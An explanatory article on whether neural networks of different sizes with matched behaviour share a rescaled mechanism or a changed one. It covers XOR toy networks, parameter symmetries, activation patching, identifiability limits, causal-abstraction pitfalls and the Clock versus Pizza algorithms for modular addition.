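# Telling a changed mechanism from a rescaled one in neural networks of different sizes that behave alike

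## What it means for a mechanism to change rather than grow

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of additions and multiplications. During training, a computer adjusts the millions or billions of numbers used in these steps until the outputs are right. Two networks trained for the same job can therefore differ in size and in every one of those numbers, yet give the same answer to every question on a test. Two networks have *matched behavior* if they produce the same outputs, or reach the same accuracy, on the inputs tested.

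Two networks that behave alike on a test may still differ in *mechanism*, the internal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. The larger network may carry out the smaller one's steps with more parts, or it may do something else, and the test happens not to include a question on which the two would disagree. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say the difference matters in practice because analyzing a large model takes a lot of resources, and researchers can study a small model instead if it shares the large one's mechanism. If the steps differ, what they learn from the small model may be false of the large one.

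### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is a *unit*, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer feeds the next. *Width* is the number of values in a layer, and *depth* is the number of layers. A layer's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input, and each number is an *activation*.

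The network's *parameters* are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them to lower the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training.

Most language models follow a design called the transformer, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool, explains for non-experts. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one Llama model needs four for "Colosseum"). Each token gets its own list of numbers, called the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it. Some components of the layers work on one position at a time, much like the plain layers of units described above. Others, called *attention heads*, bring in information from earlier positions, and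 several heads work side by side in each attention layer. A final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

### The same steps with more parts

Exclusive or, XOR for short, is a task small enough to inspect completely. The answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a full test has four questions. Here are two hand-written networks, each with two ReLU units, that get all four right:

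- Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Network B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network A measures how far apart the inputs are. Network B counts the ones, then takes off two if it has counted both.

| Input | Units in A | Units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

A mechanism is *rescaled* when two models perform the same steps but one uses more units, more copies, larger values or different coordinates. It is *changed* when the models perform different steps, so that no relabeling, rotation, copying or resizing of parts turns one model's computation into the other's. None of the six common ways to rescale a mechanism turns A into B.

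- **Reordering.** Swap A's two units, along with their weights, and nothing happens to the output. B is no reshuffled A, though: one of A's units responds to (1, 0) alone, and B has no such unit in any position.
- **Multiplying by a constant.** Make a unit's incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller. With ReLU the two factors cancel, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out formally. This alters how strongly a unit responds, never which inputs it responds to. Both units in A stay silent on (1, 1), where both units in B are active.
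- **Duplicating.** Replace a unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. A hundred copies of A's units would still be silent on (1, 1).
- **Adding parts that cancel.** Insert two identical units whose outgoing weights are +1 and −1. One could even insert B's units into A this way. The enlarged network would then contain B's activity without using it, since deleting the additions would leave every answer as it was.
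- **Rotating coordinates.** Where a network only adds and multiplies by matrices, one can rotate a whole representation and adjust whatever reads from it to match. Sun and Toneva point out that a circuit, the subset of components that is enough to reproduce a behavior, survives such a change of basis. But A gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation, and no rotation can pull identical points apart, whereas B keeps them distinct.
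- **Sharing a role.** Several imperfect units might divide up the work of one of A's units. If all they do between them is detect that x₁ exceeds x₂, the step is the old one with a larger staff.

A shorter argument settles the exact cases at once. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry as a change of parameters that leaves the output the same on all inputs, including ones outside any test. Feed both networks (½, ½): A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. No chain of exact rescalings can produce that gap. (Two trained networks nearly always differ slightly somewhere, so a tiny numerical gap would be weak evidence of different steps. Here one can also name the steps.)

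Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces such splits on its own. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting points and found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that solve the task by computing different functions. They also catalogued the exact rescalings of networks with one hidden layer, including those that connect networks of different width. Apart from reordering, each of these adds, duplicates or scales features in the units' activity. The researchers do not claim the catalogue is exhaustive, and it leaves out whatever can shift between layers in a deep network.

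Pure rescaling also occurs in real language models, because engineers use it to save computing time. *Scaling Smart* (2024) describes HyperCloning, which turns a trained language model into a wider one with the same number of layers by cloning the hidden values so that the final logits match. A related method, Net2Net, splits units into copies and shrinks their weights to compensate. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes adding a little random noise afterwards so that the copies can drift apart. At the moment of conversion, the mechanism is known to be unchanged, so any tool that reports a new one is wrong. Further training may change the mechanism.

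### False differences and false matches

A tool for comparing networks can make two kinds of error. A *false difference* is reporting a changed mechanism when the mechanism has only been rescaled. For example, subtracting the weights of network A from those of its reordered copy, number by number, gives a large result even though reordering doesn't change the mechanism. A *false match* is reporting the same mechanism when the steps have changed, as happens when someone compares A and B by their answers to the four test questions.

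Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, find that the common practice of comparing outputs misses differences that the chosen inputs don't trigger, while comparing weights directly can show a difference when the weights have only been reshuffled. They argue that a good measure should ignore whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many. A false match is worse than a false difference, because it leads researchers to apply an old explanation to a model it doesn't describe, while a false difference only wastes effort on a model they already understood. False matches are a real risk because networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as with the Clock and the Pizza, two procedures that small networks use to add numbers on a clock face, and because there are formal limits on what outputs alone can establish.

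### The level of description

Computer scientists have argued for decades over what counts as "the same steps", usually with sorting as the example. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after, then repeats the process on each side. They are one method if both are described as "divide the list, sort the pieces, put them together", but two if the description includes which items each compares. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) places algorithms between programs and functions. It counts two differently written mergesort programs as one algorithm, and mergesort and quicksort as different algorithms for one function. Yanofsky concedes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that where to draw the line "is really a subjective decision."

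Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, go further and argue that no precise definition could capture the intuition. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while a version closer to Euclid's text subtracts repeatedly. It is debatable whether these are the same algorithm, and the difference disappears on a machine so simple that it has to divide by repeated subtraction. Blass et al. also construct chains of tiny modifications that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, with no obvious step at which the change happens. Comparing checkpoints raises the same difficulty, because training is also a chain of tiny modifications.

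Sun and Toneva prove that, for neural networks, the question of whether two models share a mechanism becomes trivial if the level of description is left open. If two models count as equivalent whenever *some* description fits both, then any two models with the same outputs qualify, because any model can be described as a single step from input to output. At the opposite extreme, a description that includes every weight makes two models equivalent only if they are identical. The investigator has to choose a useful level between these extremes.

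In Sun and Toneva's own test, the number of mechanisms depends on the level of description. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions, of which four begin by sorting the list and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. From each solution they produced 100 transformers, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, all at least 96% accurate. These 600 models contain two mechanisms if we count general approaches and six if we count individual solutions. Sun and Toneva's similarity score partly reflects both levels, averaging 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting group and the rest.

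Even at a fixed level of description, more than one account of a mechanism may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR perfectly, then checked two rival algorithms against its internal values and found that both fitted without error. Whether a mechanism counts as the same or changed therefore depends on the criteria for a fit as well as on the level.

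### Activation patching and the indirect-object task

Tests like that of Méloux and colleagues use *intervention*, which means replacing or removing an internal value to see how the output changes. The most common form is *activation patching*, also known as interchange intervention. Its standard task is indirect-object identification, in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should continue with "Mary".

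In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. They propose that the model finds the names, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit consists of 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The account is good but incomplete, since the circuit failed their most demanding checks.

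The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of examples in one setup, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports its accuracy as 79.7% in another. "Matched behavior" on this task therefore means little without a description of the prompts and scoring.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure. In outline:

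1. Choose two similar sentences that call for different answers. Keep the sentence above and add a source sentence that ends "Mary gave the drink to", for which the answer is "John".
2. Run the model on the source sentence and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one head, with the saved value.
4. See whether the logits move from "Mary" toward "John". If they do, that head carries something that distinguishes the two sentences.

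Whether patching reveals a difference in mechanism depends on the source sentence. Suppose two models complete every sentence of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" correctly, but a head in the first model passes on the *position* of the repeated name, while the corresponding head in the second passes on the *name itself*. Patching that head's output from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to" pushes both models from "Mary" toward "John", because both the repeated name and its position change. Patching from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the drink to" changes the repeated name but not its position, so it doesn't change the first model's answer but pushes the second model toward "John".

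The direction of patching also matters. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, *noising* puts activations from an altered sentence into a run on the original, which shows whether a component is necessary. *Denoising* puts original activations into a run on the altered sentence, which shows whether a component is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still does the job. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers take over when the regular ones are knocked out.

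Redundancy can make two models that share a mechanism look different. Suppose a small model has one head for a job and a large model has two interchangeable heads. Someone who noises heads one at a time will find a crucial head in the small model and none in the large one, and may conclude that the large model works differently. In practice, the backup tends to be incomplete, so a reduced effect should remain visible. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss. Sun and Toneva, citing earlier work on this task, note that larger models need more components even when the interpretation stays the same. Such models share the same three steps but differ in which heads carry them out. Head numbers don't help to match the heads across models, because a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability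 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

### The Pythia models

To attribute a difference between models to size, a researcher needs models that differ in little else. Most families of language models are poorly suited to this because their developers changed the training data between sizes or kept it private. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family built for this kind of research. Its eight sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. The researchers published 154 checkpoints per model, closely spaced at the start of training, so one can compare a small and a large model at any checkpoint after exactly the same training data. A second set, trained on the same text with near-duplicates removed, lets researchers vary the data while holding size fixed.

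The control is good but incomplete. The models range from 6 layers and a width of 512 to 36 layers and a width of 5,120, but the sizes in between do not grow evenly. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one (16 rather than 24), twice the width, and half as many heads per layer. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also falls as the models grow. With only one run at each size, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of the random starting point. To separate them, Trott used nine runs with different seeds at each of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters.

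## What outputs and recordings can establish in theory

Networks A and B agree on the four XOR inputs but not on (½, ½). Other pairs of networks agree on every input and still have different internal activity. A simple example is the network y = W₂W₁x, which has two layers of weights and no ReLU. W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output y. If we replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W₂G⁻¹GW₁x. This equals the old output for every x because G⁻¹ undoes G, but the hidden vector has changed from h to Gh.

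For example, let W₁ be the identity matrix and let W₂ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the network outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. If G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), then the new W₁ is G, and the new W₂ has rows (0, 1) and (2, −3).

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| q = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
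| r = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

Before the change, p and q are the farthest apart of the three hidden vectors, at a distance of 1.41, and r is 1 away from each. Afterwards, p and q are the closest pair, at a distance of 1, while q and r are 2.24 apart. In general, the dot product of two hidden vectors changes from h·h′ to h·(GᵀG)h′. All dot products and distances therefore stay the same if GᵀG is the identity, which means that G is a rotation or a reflection. Other choices of G stretch the hidden space. The steps are still the same in different coordinates, so a tool that compares distances between hidden vectors would report a false difference here.

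The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Replacing only W₂ changes the function the network computes but leaves the hidden vectors unchanged.

### How much freedom the hidden layer has

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every setting of the weights that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. They found more freedom than G provides, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels them. For example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs.

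Braun and colleagues then moved the weights at random among equally good solutions. They tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression, a common test of whether two systems work alike. The scores depended mostly on how much irrelevant input each network carried, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

According to Braun and colleagues, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise narrows this freedom. Input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same however the computation is divided between the two matrices. Robustness to noise in the parameters can narrow it. A small error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activity, and a small error in W₁ by W₂, so large hidden values and large output weights both make the network fragile. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with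 the sum of the squared hidden values plus the sum of the squared entries of W₂.

In the example above, that sum is 4 + 4 = 8 before the change and 20 + 14 = 34 after it. The lowest sum that any weights can reach for this function on these three inputs is about 7.7. All networks that reach it have the same distances between hidden vectors, whatever their width, because their hidden vectors can differ only by rotations and reflections. For linear networks this robust, distances are a fair basis for comparison across sizes.

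The effect partly holds in ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones without changing what the networks computed. Parameter noise degraded the altered networks more than the originals, but the damage was smaller in networks with duplicated units because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

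Training alone may push networks toward the same representation. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of data, brings a certain class of deep linear networks to the same representation up to a rotation. This holds for every pair of layers and for networks of different widths and depths, even though most equally good solutions are not aligned in this way. They also list at least six ways the result can fail. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) gives the theorem and a demonstration on digit images, and leaves nonlinear networks to future work.

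In nonlinear networks, similar representations do not guarantee similar internals. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed hidden units to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and three standard similarity scores did not change significantly; one of them was 0.976 with and without the penalty. But the specialized networks used more digit-specific pathways and classified only 28% of heavily blurred images correctly, against 32% without the penalty. It is debatable whether specialization alone amounts to a changed mechanism, but the results on blurred images show that the specialized networks do not compute quite the same function as those trained without the penalty.

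### When outputs alone are enough

The freedom to choose any G depends on the network being linear. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the values that enter it generally changes the output. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that one can often recover the architecture and weights of such a network from its outputs alone. Each unit switches between inactive and active along a boundary in input space, and the output has a crease there. In the XOR example, network A has a crease where x₁ = x₂, while network B has creases where x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Someone who can try fractional inputs could map these lines and tell A from B without looking inside either network.

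Later work has broadened this result. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the outputs on only part of the input space determine the parameters, apart from reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) extends this kind of uniqueness from a restricted class of weights to generic ones. So for many plain ReLU networks, the complete function determines the parameters, apart from reorderings and rescalings that leave the function unchanged.

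This helps little with language models, because the theorems cover plain layered networks and not transformers, and a user who can only type text cannot vary an input continuously across a crease. When a network has been enlarged by cloning units, its outputs also don't show how many copies there are, because a unit and its copy produce the same crease.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

When inputs are limited and measurements are noisy, the practical question is how much evidence an experiment provides. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general answer. Each action available to an experimenter consists of setting some values, running the network and recording the result. The claim being tested might be that the network relies on feedback between its units. Its rivals are all the mechanisms that would make the claim false.

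For each rival, one can calculate how different its results would look from those of the true mechanism. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the logarithm of how much likelier a result is under the true mechanism than under the rival, and average it over the results that the true mechanism produces. He and colleagues define the *information distance* D* as this divergence for the rival that is hardest to rule out, given the best division of trials among actions:

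D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σₐ wₐ · KL(results of action a under the true mechanism ‖ results under the rival) ]

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use action a, and α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false.

- If D* = 0, a valid test asserts even a true claim with probability at most α, however many trials it runs.
- If D* is positive, a test that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. As α shrinks toward zero, the best tests come close to this bound.

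Suppose a recorded unit is on 80% of the time under the true mechanism and 50% under the only rival. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. For α = 0.05, the bound is 3.0/0.19, or about 16 trials.

He and colleagues built two networks of noisy on/off units for which D* is exactly zero as long as the experimenter sees only outputs. In the recurrent network, which contains loops, each of four units turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, and follows this rule correctly 78% to 85% of the time. In the other network, a feed-forward chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly about 70% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain.

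In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time. In the recurrent network, the input is the starting value of unit 1, which spreads to the other three units and returns through each of them, so unit 1 receives three copies of it. Unit 1 also receives two copies of every other unit's starting value. Only whether the total is odd or even matters, so pairs of copies cancel, leaving one copy of the input plus noise from all four units. The chain passes the input through two noisy copying steps, whose reliability He and colleagues set to produce exactly the same error rate.

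*Integrated information* measures how much of a network's influence over its own past and next states disappears when the network is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Input–output trials at this delay cannot establish that the recurrent network is integrated, however many are run. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

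For any chosen delay, He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same outputs at that delay. A twin built for a delay of two steps matches the original only then, and its outputs differ after one step or three. The twin is larger because it has a separate copy of every unit for each moment in time, so a network of four units needs twelve to cover two steps. Whether the mechanism counts as changed or rescaled depends on the level of description. The twin carries out the same updates with more copies, so its mechanism is rescaled if the description lists only the updates, but changed if the description includes loops in the wiring, which the twin lacks.

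### Partial recordings, and what an intervention adds

Recording a network's internal units doesn't guarantee a positive D* if some units can't be recorded. In the networks of He and colleagues, each unit updates independently of the others given the previous state. If one unit is unrecorded, a recording of the next step therefore contains no information about that unit's reliability, and mechanisms whose integrated information ranges from 0 to 1.13 bits produce identical data. The largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits, yet any valid 95% interval must have an expected width of at least 1.02 bits, regardless of the number of trials.

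Longer recordings help when one unit is hidden, but not always when two are. In the five-unit networks that He and colleagues studied, the recordings determine only the product of the two hidden units' fidelities, where a fidelity of 1 means a perfect unit and 0 means one that ignores its inputs. If the product is 0.32, the fidelities could be 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.64 and 0.5, and no recording, however long, can distinguish the two pairs. Similarly, in the linear network, a factor can move between W₁ and W₂ without changing their product.

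Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value, even once, distinguishes explanations that no amount of passive observation can tell apart in this case. The chosen value carries none of that unit's own noise, so the two fidelities no longer enter every result as a product.

### Many explanations of one network

Even when an experimenter can read and change every unit, more than one explanation may pass the tests. Two rival algorithms fitted one small XOR network. Méloux and colleagues also tested every possible circuit in that network by removing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did, which could each be read as a consistent set of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways.

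When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates.

A researcher who finds different valid explanations for a small model and a large one may wrongly conclude that their mechanisms differ. Each model can have many valid explanations, and the search may have found a different one for each. It is safer to test the small model's explanation directly on the large model.

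The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ in only one connection, and training a network of a dozen units on four questions does little to narrow it to one solution. Language models are trained on far more varied data. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families and found fewer alternative groups behind confident answers than behind uncertain ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which a circuit's components change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same.

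Méloux and colleagues are open to the view that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it predicts what a model will do and how to change it, it can be useful even if another explanation does equally well. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control one model, but when the question is whether the mechanism has changed, the answer may depend on which explanation they started from.

### Alignment maps that fit too much

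Researchers often use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The network passes if swapping an internal value between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Because a variable may be spread over many units, they first train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that transforms the hidden vector so that the variable has its own coordinates.

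Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any reversible function, every network passes the test for every algorithm that solves its task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some hidden vector that produces it. If the hidden vector still identifies the input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then select a hidden vector that gives the desired answer. Because the map does the computation, the test result no longer gives any information about the network.

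This also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues applied nonlinear maps to Pythia models on the indirect-object task and got nearly perfect scores even from randomly initialized models. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Comparing checkpoints with this map would have wrongly indicated the same mechanism before and after the model learned the task. The scores collapsed when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, so testing on new names is a simple safeguard.

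Another option is to restrict the map to linear functions. In the same experiments, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's real ability. But a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes such storage in small recurrent networks but reports that no example was known in a pretrained large language model.

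*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. For example, one could add a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model derived grammatical number from gender.

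They found what looks like a real instance in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Using a slightly stretched rotation, they located a "carry the one" variable for adding two-digit numbers, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions, but not proof, because other components might have compensated for the loss. The result shows why researchers who make a successful swap should also check whether the model depends on the value under normal operation.

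### Specific changes and unspecified ones

The theoretical results are most encouraging when the possible mechanisms are few and known. In one of the two hypothetical models described earlier, a head passes on the position of a repeated name; in the other, it passes on the name itself. The models answer ordinary prompts identically, so D* is zero for anyone who sees only those answers. Patching from a sentence that changes the name but keeps its position distinguishes them. If the patch flips the answer 90% of the time in one model and 10% in the other, the divergence is about 1.76, and the lower bound for α = 0.05 is fewer than two interventions. The hard part is thinking of the right intervention. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 specific claims about circuits in language models in this way.

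A developer with a new model would often prefer a broader assurance that nothing important has changed. Under the same theory, the rivals to that claim include every mechanism that behaves like the old one under all the planned interventions but differently under some other intervention. For such a rival the divergence is zero, so D* is also zero, and repeating the same tests cannot help. The developer has to narrow the claim to a stated set of possible changes or widen the set of interventions.

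## Small networks that add numbers on a clock face: two algorithms or one

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2. Researchers have named two candidate mechanisms for this task and looked for both in trained networks that give the same answers. The task is small enough to test on every possible input, which also makes it convenient for trying out weight comparisons and learning-coefficient estimates.

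### Adding 8 and 6 in two ways

The two mechanisms are called Clock and Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers 0 to 11 on a circle, 30° apart, and representing each by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. For example, 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, at (−1, 0).

*Clock* adds the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it needs the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

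- cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v
- sin(u + v) = sin u · cos v + cos u · sin v

For 8 and 6, these give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The Clock algorithm therefore has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

*Pizza* averages the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, on the opposite side of the center. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 30° and 210°, and every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives the same direction for both ends of a line, since 2 × 30° = 60° and 2 × 210° = 420°, which is equivalent to 60°.

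Doubling the angle doesn't require multiplying one input by the other, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applying the first formula to the midpoint of 8 and 6 gives one coordinate, 0.32, and applying it again after a 45° turn gives the other, 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 2.

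Pizza's weakness is that the midpoint can be close to the center. Its distance from the center is |cos(π(a − b)/12)|, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but 0 for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8), for example, have different sums, 8 and 10, but both have their midpoint at the center.

Both methods finish by comparing the result with the position of each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores, or logits, are:

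- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer gets the highest score in both cases, except that all of Pizza's scores are zero for exact opposites.

### What distinguished the two trained models

Neel Nanda and colleagues described Clock in a small transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later reported that similar networks often do something else. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of numbers, and trained on 80% of them. Their two main examples are one-layer transformers. Model B has ordinary attention, in which the inputs determine both the attention weights and the values those weights multiply, so it can form the products that Clock needs. Model A has attention weights fixed at a constant, so its attention layer can only add. Both models answer correctly on all the held-out pairs.

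Each model places the numbers on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the angle between neighboring numbers is k/59 of a full turn. The main circles in Model A have frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and they compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, the numbers 20 and 10 are almost opposite each other on the circle with frequency 3, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the center. On the circle with frequency 17, their midpoint is 0.93 from the center.

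Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* asks whether a small change to the first number's embedding (the list of values that represents it on entering the network) affects a logit in the same way as a small change to the second's:

s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

Here Q is the logit for answer c, and E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. In a perfect Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the score is 1. In a perfect Clock, the angle between the two gradients is w(a − b), and its cosine averages 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

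*Distance irrelevance* uses the logit of the correct answer, which in Pizza depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

q = (average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread of the correct logit over all pairs)

The spread is the standard deviation. A perfect Pizza scores 0, because pairs with the same difference all get the same correct logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. A perfect Clock has no score, because its correct logits never vary and the formula becomes 0/0. A real Clock's score therefore reflects the small variation left by imperfect training.

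Some of these figures are more informative than others. Constant attention almost forces the gradients in Model A to be symmetric, because nearly everything its later layers receive depends on the sum of the two embeddings. The high score follows mostly from the network's design, so it is little evidence of what the network learned in training.

A more direct test was to keep one circle at a time in the embeddings and compare the logits with each formula. In Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza. The 75% is therefore not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

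With only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no answers right at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. Model B's accuracy on isolated circles did not depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%. Model A also has three fainter circles with doubled frequencies, where pairs that are opposite on the first three circles lie close together. With all six circles, Model A answers everything correctly.

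### A transition that moves with width

To see when each mechanism appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the usual matrix of attention weights, J is a matrix of ones, and α is the *attention rate*, from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. The researchers trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with a width of 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512. Networks with low rates mostly scored as Pizza, and those with high rates mostly scored as Clock. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so widening a network near the boundary while keeping its attention rate fixed can turn a Clock score into a Pizza score.

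Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the plain layers more than it helps attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. They also tried a width of 1,024 with fully ordinary attention and, after several attempts, obtained a network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by both measurements.

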